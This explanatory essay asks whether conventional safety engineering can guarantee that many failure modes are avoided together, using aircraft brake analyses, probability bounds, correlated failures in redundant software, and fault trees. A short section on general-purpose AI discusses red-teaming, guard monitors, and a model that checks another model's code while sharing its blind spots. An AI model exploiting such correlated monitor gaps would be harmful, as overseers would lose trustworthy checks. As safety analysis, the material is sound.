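# Can conventional software engineering guarantee safety against many failure modes at once in powerful systems?

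## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Software safety engineering is the effort to keep computer-controlled systems from harming people, property or the environment. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics with nearly forty years in the field, recalls in a column for Communications of the ACM that software seldom controlled dangerous machinery directly until about 1980. Software now controls most such machinery. Engineers make this software safe largely by listing the ways a system can fail and dealing with each one. A harder question is whether the resulting system avoids all of those failures together, and whether anyone could know that it does.

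### A wheel brake and its list of failures

In 2011, SAE International, which issues engineering standards, published a worked example about the wheel brakes of an imaginary airliner for 300 to 350 passengers. In the final design, a two-channel control computer reads the pilot's pedals and the speed of the wheels, and commands eight valves, one for each braked wheel. If pressure drops in the hydraulic circuit containing these valves, a selector valve switches to a second circuit, which the pedals work mechanically. If the second circuit's pump fails too, an accumulator (a reservoir of pressurised fluid) takes its place.

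Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, turned this design into a mathematical model and, with advice from brake specialists, listed how its parts can fail. Among the entries are these:

- a hydraulic pump stops supplying pressure;
- a valve sticks open, or closed, or where it last stood;
- a brake piston sticks in the "on" position;
- a sensor, or part of the control computer, sends a wrong signal;
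- the selector valve fails to switch circuits.

The whole list has 33 entries, which become 261 possible faults in the model, since many parts occur in several copies.

Suppose an engineer finds a remedy for every entry on this list. The engineer then has 33 separate findings, each of the form "if this part fails in this way, the brakes still work correctly". These findings don't cover two faults at once, and 261 faults make 33,930 pairs. Engineers look for the dangerous combinations with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a harmful event back to the combinations of faults behind it. The findings also don't cover failures that nobody listed, or failures that a remedy introduces. The brake example contains one of these. In earlier versions of the design, the accumulator sat downstream of the selector valve, where a fault in it could apply the brakes without a command. SAE reported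 the flaw in its third version and moved the accumulator in the fourth. Bozzano and colleagues found the same flaw in the second version, where SAE had not reported it.

### Failure modes, hazards, mitigations and joint avoidance

A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a system or one of its parts can fail. A *specification* is a statement of what the system must and must not do. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell say that a system can fail either because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

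A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that leads to harm in some circumstances. *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, 2016) follows Leveson in defining those circumstances as the worst case, so a helicopter too close to terrain is in a hazardous state even if it does not hit it. For the airliner, a stuck valve is a failure mode, and brakes that lock during the take-off run are a hazard. A valve may stick without creating a hazard if its circuit is idle at the time.

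A *mitigation* is a change or safeguard meant to make one failure mode rarer or less harmful. Some mitigations work without a complete list of causes. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every way the ship could sink. But it also describes a safeguard that caused an accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

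*Joint avoidance* means that a single system avoids every relevant failure mode over its whole period of use. This requires more than showing that each failure mode can be avoided separately, because the best design for avoiding one may not be the best for avoiding another. For example, SAE's first and simplest brake design had one hydraulic circuit and one control unit. Bozzano and colleagues calculated that it was more likely than any later version to lose all braking, but less likely than any of them to brake a single wheel unintentionally.

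### Safety and reliability

Reliability is the regularity with which a system or part performs as specified. Safety is freedom from accidents, at least to an acceptable degree. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the field's standard taxonomy, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists them as separate attributes. Either can rise while the other falls. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on products with machine-learned parts, gives an example from Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve that lets gas escape early makes a tank safer even if its walls are thin.

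A system can also cause harm when everything in it works. Thomas (2017), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its software kept the thrust reversers shut until each main landing-gear leg carried about 6.3 tonnes, a sensible precaution against the reversers opening in flight. The aircraft touched down on its right leg, and the left leg settled nine seconds later. Until then the reversers stayed shut, and the pilots could not override the software. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, and two people died. The crew's decisions mattered more than the software, because they landed too fast, with a strong tailwind, when they could still have aborted the landing. Even so, the software behaved as its designers had intended, and the delay used up runway. Thomas (2016) gives the Boeing 787 battery fires as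 another example. Shutting down the electronics also shut down the ventilation, so smoke could not be directed out of the cabin, although the software had met all its requirements.

A list of failure modes that covers only broken parts omits both events. Researchers found the same limit when they reworked another of SAE's wheel-brake examples, from its standard for safety assessment. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the standard method treated human operators mainly as a remedy for equipment failures and left software out of its failure calculations, relying instead on a rigorous development process. The rival method, which treats safety as a control problem, produced requirements to prevent hazards in which no component fails. Leveson invented that method, so the comparison is hardly neutral, but the omissions are documented.

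### The conventional toolkit

Engineers use a fairly settled set of tools on a system like the brake. They start with written requirements, which state what the system must achieve in the world and must never do. In hazard analysis, they search methodically for ways harm could arise, working forwards from failing parts or backwards from accidents. Redundancy means giving more than one part the same job, as with the two hydraulic circuits. In code review, programmers check one another's work for errors. In testing, they run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the requirements. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, meets its specification. An assurance case (or safety case) is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

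*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) arranges these activities into an eight-step process modelled on aircraft flight control. Engineers repeat the analysis until it settles. For example, if they add a fire-suppression system to protect an electronics bay, they must then consider what happens when that system fails. Checking the finished software against its specification is slow and expensive, but Bloomfield and Rushby think the industry knows how to do it, mostly through code review, automated code analysis and testing, with very little formal verification. They think that finding the hazards, confirming that the safety requirements cover them, and making the overall case are harder and more prone to failure.

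### What "guarantee" can mean

In the strictest sense, a guarantee is a proof under stated assumptions. SAE requires that unintended locking of all the wheels be extremely rare. Bozzano and colleagues restated this as a requirement that it never happen, and checked that requirement against their model of the brake with every part working. In the model, hydraulic pressure is a whole number from 0 to 10, a wheel is either rolling or stopped, nearly every part reacts instantly, and the accumulator never runs empty. Such a proof holds without exception within the model, but does not cover a real accumulator that runs empty.

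A guarantee can also be an upper bound on the probability of failure. For a critical aircraft function, the bound might be one failure in a billion hours. Bozzano and colleagues then gave each fault in the model a probability, such as 3.25 in a million for a valve that fails closed, and computed that the final design's chance of losing all wheel braking was 4.51 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one in two billion. No single fault could cause this loss, but six pairs of faults and 627 sets of three could.

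The figure of 4.51 × 10⁻¹⁰ is a lower bound on the true value in the model, because the computer ran out of time before it had searched the larger combinations of faults. The missing amount is probably tiny, since five independent faults seldom coincide. The assumption of independence is weaker, because both channels of the control computer sit in one unit in the final design. Bozzano and colleagues note that in very rare situations this could break the assumption that the channels fail separately, but they left that analysis for later. The figure also excludes mistakes in the design of the software, which are not random faults with known rates.

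The weakest sense of "guarantee" is well-founded confidence without a proof or a bound. Bloomfield and Rushby want every assurance case to include judgements of how safe the system is and how far to trust that assessment. If someone is 95% confident that the failure rate is at most one in a billion, there is still a 5% chance that the real rate is higher, perhaps much higher. The textbook chapter argues that a full guarantee of safety is impossible for any nontrivial system, because wrong assumptions, incomplete requirements and behaviour outside the model always leave some room for accidents. It says practitioners aim instead to demonstrate an acceptable level of risk.

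The tools differ in whether they can supply a proof, a bound or confidence. Only formal verification yields a proof, except for programs small enough to test on every possible input. A bound needs measured rates, which can come from records of how often parts wear out, from long use, or from tests that follow the system's *operational profile*, the mix of inputs and conditions it meets in real use. Redundancy improves a bound only as far as engineers can show that the duplicate parts do not fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that independently developed versions of a program make a system more reliable, but they find it very difficult to quantify the gain. Code review, hazard analysis and ordinary testing supply confidence. An assurance case combines the available proofs, bounds and judgements, and cannot be stronger than they are.

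Joint avoidance is harder to establish because a proof or bound covers only the failure modes written into the specification or model, and no method of hazard analysis can guarantee that the list is complete, according to the textbook chapter. So a claim that a system avoids *every* relevant failure mode depends partly on confidence that the list is complete, however rigorous the rest of the argument is.

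### Two kinds of powerful system

One kind of powerful system is conventional software that a great deal depends on, such as flight control or the protection system of a nuclear reactor. People wrote its instructions and, with enough effort, can trace an output back to particular lines of code, and those lines back to a requirement.

The other kind is the general-purpose AI system, such as the large language model behind a chatbot or coding agent. Its developers write a training program, which adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the system performs well on data and tasks. The system's behaviour comes from this training, and nobody specifies it beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that assurance normally depends on understanding how an implementation works in every circumstance, and that this is seldom feasible when the behaviour is learned. A second difficulty is that the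 makers of a general-purpose model do not know where people will use it. They therefore lack the description of the environment from which requirements and hazard analysis begin, and much of that work falls to whoever builds a particular application.

The remaining methods mostly test the system from outside. They include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby judged in 2024 that such methods give very low confidence. According to the textbook chapter, probably no one can say what correct behaviour means for many learned models, but there is more hope of making the systems around them safe. Engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts, and the chapter recommends treating a learned model as another such part, with safeguards outside it. For tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it, Bloomfield and Rushby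 favour a similar approach, in which a simpler, well-understood "guard" checks what the model does.

Some AI developers expect standard engineering practice to be enough. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, for example, wrote in 2021 that with the safety practices common in other engineering fields "we'll get there". Some safety researchers disagree. Steven Byrnes replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) that those practices start from an exact understanding of what a system should do in every situation that matters, and that nobody has that understanding for an AI that can found and run a company by itself.

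## What mathematics says about many separate mitigations

Suppose engineers have mitigated every failure mode on a list and estimated how often each will still occur. The whole system's risk depends on these estimates and on whether a single failure is enough to cause harm or several safeguards have to fail first.

### When one failure is enough

Take two failure modes, A and B, either of which causes harm. The probability that at least one of them occurs in a given year is

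P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term corrects for the years in which both failures occur, which the first two terms count twice. It cannot be negative, so the probability of harm is at most the sum of the two probabilities. That probability is also at least the larger of the two, since harm occurs in every year with either failure. Adding more failure modes one at a time extends these limits to any number of them, so the probability of harm is at least the largest single probability and at most the sum of them all. The upper limit, called the union bound, holds even when the failures are not independent, that is, when the occurrence of one changes the probability of others.

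If a system has 200 failure modes, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the probabilities add up to 2%. If the modes are independent, the chance of harm is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 1.98%. If they always occur together, it is only 0.01%. For rare failures, then, an engineer who doesn't know how the modes depend on one another can add their probabilities and lose almost nothing.

This bound supports working through a list of failure modes one at a time. Keeping each of the 200 modes below one in 200 million a year keeps the total below one in a million a year. But joint avoidance means avoiding every failure for the whole period of use, so the probabilities add up across years as well as across modes. For the system above, the bound rises from 2% for one year to 60% for 30 years. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one in 30 years is about 45%.

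The sum is valid only if all 200 probabilities describe the same finished system. If an engineer measures the first failure mode and then installs a remedy for the second, the measurement describes the system as it was before the remedy. Small side effects matter because there are so many pairs of mitigations and failure modes. Suppose each of the 200 mitigations adds one in a million to the yearly probability of each of the other 199 modes. Each addition is a hundredth of the mode's original probability, too small to notice in any single case. Together, the 39,800 additions come to almost 4%, which raises the bound from 2% to about 6%. Side effects can also be zero or favourable, as when a better power supply makes several failures rarer at once, but when there are many mitigations, harmful side effects must be very small before they can be ignored.

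### Failures that are not on the list

The bound also assumes that the list is complete, so that every harmful event falls under at least one listed mode. If *u* is the yearly probability of harm from something nobody listed, the total yearly probability of harm is at most 2% + *u*. The 200 estimates contain no information about *u*.

Some evidence suggests that unlisted faults could add up to a large risk. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite a study by Adams of problem reports from large IBM systems. The rarest faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years, but they made up a third of all the faults found. A fault that rare adds 0.02% a year, so a hundred of them would add 2%, as much as the entire list in the example. Adams was not counting hazards in safety-critical software, so the study gives no value for *u*, but it suggests that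 *u* may consist of many faults too rare for anyone to have seen.

Engineers can rely less on a list of causes by listing harms instead. For example, the requirement that an aircraft's wheels never lock without a command covers every cause of such locking, including causes nobody has thought of. Engineers must still show that the requirement holds, which usually means examining the causes, and the list of harms must itself be complete.

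### When several safeguards must all fail

Many mitigations act as backups, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. For two safeguards,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has occurred).

Multiplying the two failure rates replaces the last term with plain P(B), and only independence justifies that. Suppose each safeguard fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million. If the second always fails when the first does, both fail on 1 demand in 1,000, and the second safeguard is worthless. If they never fail on the same demand, the joint probability is zero. Without information about dependence, the probability that all the safeguards fail can lie anywhere from zero up to the smallest of their individual failure probabilities. (For two safeguards, the lower limit rises above zero only if their failure probabilities add up to more than 1.)

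So not knowing how failures depend on each other hardly mattered for the 200 failure modes, but it matters enormously for backups. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli describe a system that takes a majority vote among three versions of a control program. Each version runs once a second and gives a wrong answer one time in a million. The system fails if at least two versions are wrong at once. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

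Butler and Finelli show that a test for independence could easily mislead engineers. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two given versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a test lasting 100 years would have only about an 8% chance of showing even one joint failure, and the engineers would probably conclude that the versions were independent. Butler and Finelli also point out that the probability of a given pair of versions failing together cannot exceed the failure probability of the voted system. To show that the system is extremely reliable, engineers must therefore show that joint failures are at least as rare, and Butler and Finelli saw no feasible way to do this by experiment.

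### Why separately written programs fail together

Having two teams separately write a program to the same specification does not guarantee that their mistakes will be unrelated. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this holds even when the teams work in perfect isolation.

Their argument starts from all the programs that teams might write for a given specification. For any input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of these programs that fail on it. This proportion measures how difficult the input is. If a team's program is a random draw from the whole population, its probability of failure on a random input is the average difficulty, E[θ], taken over the operational profile. Now draw two programs separately. On a particular input *x*, neither draw affects the other, so both programs fail with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). Averaging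 over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard. Otherwise, two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

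The following figures, chosen for easy arithmetic, show the size of the effect.

| Kind of input | Share of inputs | One version fails | Both versions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All inputs | 100% | 0.0109 | 0.0010009 |

If failures were independent, both versions would fail with probability 0.0109 × 0.0109, or about 0.00012. The true figure is about 8.4 times as high because one version's failure makes it more likely that the input is hard. Once one version has failed, there is a 92% chance that the input was hard, and the chance that the other version also fails rises from 1.1% to 9.2%. A second version is still well worth having in this example, since it makes failures about 11 times rarer, but a calculation that assumed independence would give a factor of about 92.

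A second version helps less when nearly all the failures fall on a few very hard inputs. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example of a program with five possible inputs. One input is easy and makes up 99% of use, but most programs that teams might write would fail on two of the rare ones. A single version fails with probability 0.0058. If the versions failed independently, a pair would fail with probability of about 0.00003, but the actual figure is 0.0037, so the second version removes only about a third of the failures.

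More versions help less than one would expect, too. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect of majority voting for a population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. To bring the failure probability below one in a billion, independence predicts that 5 versions are enough. With the spread of difficulty they assumed, it takes 17. Extra versions can even do harm. If there are inputs on which more than half of all programs would fail, then the more versions vote, the more certain it becomes that the majority is wrong on those inputs. Eckhardt and Lee chose these distributions to illustrate the theory, because no measurements were available. (Knight and Leveson's experiment the following year found that separately written programs did fail together more often than independence predicts.)

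The same mathematics applies to hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes an emergency cooling system that works if at least one of its two identical pumps starts. One pump's failure to start suggests that conditions are hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, some conditions stop every such pump and the rest stop none, so a second pump does not make the system more reliable. Engineers often express this dependence as a single number, the beta-factor, the probability that a failure in one channel (here, one pump) comes with failures in the others from a common cause. Littlewood doubts that one fixed number is enough, because work that makes each channel more reliable may not affect the common causes.

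### Forcing the versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. In their model a manager makes the teams work differently, for instance in different programming languages or with different ways of testing. The two development methods then have separate difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B, and

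P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When the two methods are identical, it equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, suppose method A fails with probability 0.019 on half the inputs and 0.001 on the rest, and method B does the reverse. Each fails on 1% of inputs overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.0001. The actual probability is 0.000019, about a fifth of that.

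Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. They report that Littlewood and Miller computed the covariance from two sets of experimental data and found it positive in one and negative in the other. The negative case was rather contrived, and establishing it took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, more than any real project would have.

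They do think that forced diversity is usually sensible. If two methods are of equal average quality, a pair of versions made by different methods should be more reliable than a pair made by the same method, unless exactly the same inputs are hard for both methods. But if method B is much worse than method A, a pair with one version from each can be less reliable than two versions made by A. The advantage also does not automatically carry over to majority voting, where one can construct cases in which three different methods do worse than one.

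All these formulas describe averages over the programs that teams might have written. A manager can use them to choose how to organise a project, but they do not give the reliability of the two programs the teams actually deliver, which may fail on entirely separate inputs or on the same ones. Littlewood and colleagues point out that two versions, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, do not simply make a system with a failure probability of one in a million, and somebody has to measure the system itself.

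*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the formula to software that AI models write and other AI models check. It replaces the two difficulty functions with the probability that the writing model produces a flaw and the probability that the checking model misses it. Ghanem argues that if both models learned from similar data, the checker is likely to overlook the flaws that the writer tends to produce, which makes the covariance positive. Comparing how often the checker misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted by someone else would give an estimate of the covariance. If the two rates are equal, the models fail independently in the sense that their covariance is zero. Ghanem treats it as an untested hypothesis that models which write, defend and attack software all fail together in this way.

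### One fixed system with many properties

Probability aside, separate guarantees can be combined by simple logic. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an endless sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. A program has a property if every run it can produce belongs to that set. If all its runs belong to two sets, they also belong to the overlap. So if one fixed system has each of 200 properties, it has all 200 together, and no further proof is necessary.

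Alpern and Schneider distinguish two kinds of property. A *safety property*, in this technical sense, requires that some bad thing never happens, such as the wheels locking without a command. If a run violates a safety property, there is a definite point after which no continuation of the run can satisfy it. The overlap of any two safety properties is also a safety property. A *liveness property* requires that some good thing eventually happens, and however a run begins, it can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property. Engineers need both kinds, because a brake controller that never did anything would never apply the brakes without a command but would be useless.

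Two properties of either kind may be impossible to satisfy in the same run. One might require that a valve eventually stays open for good, and another that it eventually stays shut. A designer can build a system that meets either requirement alone, but no run can meet both. So avoiding several failure modes together takes more than a working design for each one. The logical argument above applies only where the system stays the same throughout.

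When engineers fix faults one at a time, each patch changes the program, so the checks on earlier fixes were made on a program that has since been replaced. After 200 patches, there may be 200 successful checks, each on a different program. A patch cannot undo earlier fixes if it only removes some of the program's possible runs and adds no new ones, because any property that held for every earlier run still holds for the runs that remain. Few patches meet this condition. Even a safeguard that halts a machine when something goes wrong usually adds new runs, in which the machine stops where it used to continue.

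Littlewood and colleagues note that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability. They say the cautious course is to treat a patched program as new and count only failure-free operation since the last change. Checking the final version against all 200 properties would close the gap more directly. But if a check fails, the engineers have to patch the program and repeat the checks, and this cycle may never end if two requirements conflict.

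### Reasoning about parts

A large system may be too complicated to check as a whole, so engineers try to establish what each part does and work out from that how the system behaves. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, they show that if a part's inputs satisfy certain conditions, its outputs will satisfy others. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) describes a well-known version by Abadi and Lamport, in which a part meets its specification in any run where it behaves as required or its surroundings break the stated conditions.

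The method can handle parts that depend on each other. Suppose two controllers exchange pressure readings once a second, and engineers have shown that each will keep its next reading at 10 or below as long as every reading it has received was 10 or below. Each guarantee relies on the other, but if both controllers start at 10 or below, neither can be the first to go above it, so neither ever does. The same argument does not work for liveness. If each controller guarantees only that it will eventually send a message after receiving one, both may wait forever without breaking their guarantees.

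Some assumptions are about the world outside the system, and no proof about the parts can make them true. The Airbus software at Warsaw relied on a landed aircraft having weight on both main legs, but for nine seconds after touchdown the aircraft did not have weight on both.

Other guarantees can fail when parts are joined, even if every part works correctly. The best-studied examples come from computer security. *Noninterference* is a property of systems that handle both secret and public information. Goguen and Meseguer's original definition requires that deleting all the secret inputs would leave the public outputs unchanged. Researchers use looser versions for systems whose inputs don't fully determine their outputs. One requires that whatever a public user sees be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs, so that the user can't rule any of them out.

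McLean shows that keeping a system's inputs secret is not a property that can be defined as a set of runs. Suppose a system can produce every conceivable run. A public user learns nothing about the secret input, because any public output could have occurred with any secret input. Now remove all the runs except those in which the system copies its secret input to its public output. Each remaining run was possible in the secure system, but the new system leaks everything. Security here depends on which other runs could have happened, so neither the simple argument about overlapping sets nor Abadi and Lamport's method of composition covers it.

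Joining two secure systems can also produce an insecure one. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) gives a small example. System A receives and sends any number of secret messages. At some point it sends a public signal, "stop", and then publicly announces whether the number of secret messages before the signal was odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about the secret inputs, because A could always have sent one more secret message of its own, which would have changed the answer. System B works the same way but receives "stop" instead of sending it.

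Brackin and colleagues then connect the two, so that A's secret outputs go to B, B's go to A, and A's "stop" signal goes to B. Every message between them now appears in both counts. If no secret message arrives from outside, A and B must both announce "odd" or both announce "even". If one arrives, it appears in only one count and the announcements differ. A public user who sees "odd" from one and "even" from the other therefore knows that somebody has sent a secret message, although neither system has changed or malfunctioned.

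Brackin's co-author McCullough had earlier found a similar example, and McLean traced the problem to feedback. The version of noninterference in McCullough's example still holds when one system passes information to another and gets nothing back, but it may fail when information flows both ways. McLean worked out a case in which two systems that each leak nothing form a combined system that leaks about 0.17 bits with each public output.

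These failures have remedies. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference still holds when systems are connected without feedback, and found a way of connecting them that preserves it even with feedback. Brackin and colleagues use a stricter property called restrictiveness. Roughly, a restrictive system responds to a public input in the same way whether or not a secret input came just before it. System B in their example does not meet this requirement. Connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system. Engineers can therefore have guarantees that still hold after composition, but they may have to require more of each part than it would need on its own.

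### Two correct features that conflict

Sometimes each part of a design is correct, but the requirements cannot all be met at once. Software engineers call this a *feature interaction*. For example, the outer door of a laboratory might have a fire-safety feature that unlocks it whenever there is smoke, so that people can get out, and a security feature that locks it whenever the intruder alarm sounds. Each feature meets its own requirement, but if there is smoke while the alarm is sounding, the door must be both locked and unlocked. No program can satisfy both requirements then, and what the door does may depend on which feature sent its command last.

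The designers can resolve the conflict by giving fire priority. But this changes the security requirement to "locked during an intruder alarm, *unless there is smoke*", which gives an intruder who wants the door open a reason to light a fire. If smoke occurs on 1 day in 1,000 and an intruder alarm on 1 day in 100, both would occur on 1 day in 100,000 if they were independent. Intruders who start fires make the covariance positive, so the two coincide more often than that.

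The number of possible conflicts grows quickly as features are added. Two hundred features form 19,900 pairs, and checking every pair would still miss conflicts that arise only among three or more features. For example, if three emergency devices share a battery that can power only two at once, any two will work together, and the problem appears only when all three switch on. Two hundred features form more than 1.3 million groups of three.

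## How safety engineers analyse failures that combine

Engineers cannot check every combination of faults, so they search for the combinations that can cause a particular harm. A simplified version of the airliner's brake, with six parts, illustrates the method. In the normal circuit, a pump supplies the pressure and a computer with two channels controls it. The circuit needs the pump and at least one channel. If the normal circuit fails, a selector valve switches to a second circuit, which draws pressure from a second pump or, if that has stopped, from an accumulator.

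### One part at a time

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers take each part in turn, list the ways it can fail, and trace what each failure does to the whole system. With one failure mode for each part, the small brake gives this table:

| Failure | Effect on braking |
|---|---|
| First pump stops | Second circuit takes over |
| Computer channel 1 stops | None, channel 2 takes over |
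| Computer channel 2 stops | None, channel 1 takes over |
| Selector valve sticks in its normal position | None while the normal circuit works |
| Second pump stops | None while the normal circuit works |
| Accumulator is empty | None while either pump works |

No row ends with the loss of all braking, so no single failure in the table can cause it. But the aircraft loses all braking if the first pump stops while the selector valve is stuck, and the table doesn't include that pair. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) describe this restriction to single causes as a general limitation of FMEA in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*.

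Engineers often score failures to decide which to deal with first. Sulaman and colleagues rated each failure in a car's collision-avoidance system from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and detectability, and multiplied the three ratings. An attacker posing as a measuring device got the highest severity rating but scored only 15 overall, because an attack seemed unlikely. A radar or camera error with a severity of 3 scored 18. This kind of ranking helps engineers divide their effort, but it can put a possible catastrophe below a lesser problem.

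### Working back from a harm

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). Engineers start with one harmful event, such as the loss of all braking. They work out what could cause it directly, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach failures of single parts. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone.

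Write P1 and P2 for the failures of the two pumps, C1 and C2 for the failures of the two computer channels, S for a stuck selector valve and A for an empty accumulator. Then:

- normal circuit lost = P1 OR (C1 AND C2)
- second circuit unavailable = S OR (P2 AND A)
- all braking lost = normal circuit lost AND second circuit unavailable

Multiplying out the last line, much as in ordinary algebra, pairs each way of losing the normal circuit with each way of losing the second:

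- P1 and S
- P1, P2 and A
- C1, C2 and S
- C1, C2, P2 and A

These four sets are the tree's *minimal cut sets*, the combinations that cause the harm but would not if any one failure were removed. The six failures can form 63 combinations. Of these, 25 cause a loss of braking, and each of the 25 contains at least one of the four minimal cut sets. The six pairs and 627 sets of three that Bozzano and colleagues found in the full-sized brake are also minimal cut sets.

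Suppose each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present on a given landing, independently of the others. The chance is then one in a million for the pair, one in a billion for each set of three, and one in a trillion for the set of four, so nearly all the risk comes from the pair. A better pump or selector valve would make the brake safer, but a third computer channel would make almost no difference.

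The figure for the selector valve depends on maintenance as well as design, because a stuck valve has no effect until someone needs it. If the valve sticks once in 100,000 hours on average and mechanics check it every 200 hours, it is stuck about 0.1% of the time. If they check it every 2,000 hours, it is stuck about 1% of the time, and the loss of all braking becomes nearly ten times as likely with the same brake design.

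### Causes that several parts share

Now suppose that both computer channels and the selector valve take their electricity from one power supply, W. If W fails, both channels stop and the valve cannot switch. W therefore belongs on both sides of the tree:

- normal circuit lost = P1 OR W OR (C1 AND C2)
- second circuit unavailable = S OR W OR (P2 AND A)

When engineers multiply this out, one of the products is "W AND W", which is just W, so the power supply is a cut set by itself. If it fails on 1 landing in 100,000, the chance of losing all braking rises from about 1 in a million to about 11 in a million. An engineer who calculated the two sides separately and multiplied the results would still get about 1 in a million, because that calculation treats W as two power supplies that both have to fail.

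The failures in the Boeing 787 battery fires were dependent, since the same malfunction produced the smoke and shut down the ventilation. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) reports that the battery's manufacturer had expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

A fault tree contains only the shared causes that somebody has put into it, so engineers search separately for others in *common-cause analysis*. Those who follow ARP4761, SAE's guidelines for assessing aircraft safety, inspect each zone of the aircraft for parts that could damage nearby parts, such as a pipe that could leak onto wiring. They also consider events that could affect several systems at once, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre. Then they check each AND gate in the fault tree to see whether one mistake in design, manufacture or maintenance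 could cause all the events under it.

Some shared causes will escape this search. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, makes an allowance for them with the beta-factor (β), the share of a channel's failures that also strike the others. If each of two channels fails with probability *p*, then

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

If two channels each fail on 1 demand in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on 1 demand in 100 million. If 5% of each channel's failures are shared, shared failures disable both channels on 5 demands in a million, while independent failures coincide on about 9 in a billion. The pair is then about 500 times more likely to fail than if all failures were independent. In the simplest version of the model, a shared cause disables every channel, so adding a third would not reduce the 5 in a million. To get well below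 that figure, engineers have to reduce β, the fraction of failures that are shared, or make each channel more reliable without increasing the shared failures.

Engineers rarely have records of enough joint failures to measure β, so the standard offers a scoring scheme that gives credit for precautions such as keeping the channels apart and building them differently. The resulting estimate applies to hardware failures. If both channels run the same program on the same inputs, a programming error will affect both, so β for that error is close to 100%.

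### Why aircraft software has levels and not failure rates

An engineer can measure how often pumps of a certain type wear out and put that rate into a fault tree. An aircraft's software instead fails when it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, and nobody knows before the aircraft enters service which inputs those are or how often they will occur.

Civil aviation deals with this by controlling how companies develop software. SAE's ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761 covers the safety assessment. Together they assign each function a level based on the worst harm an error could contribute to. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, then lists what developers must achieve at each level.

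| Worst effect of an error | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | A | 71 |
| Hazardous, with serious or fatal injury to a few people | B | 69 |
| Major | C | 62 |
| Minor | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | E | 0 |

The objectives include tracing each line of code to a requirement, having someone other than the programmer check the work, and testing thoroughly. At level C, for example, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program applies the brakes when the wheels are turning *and* the pilot is pressing the pedals, the testers need one case in which both conditions are true and two in which only one is true, a different one each time.

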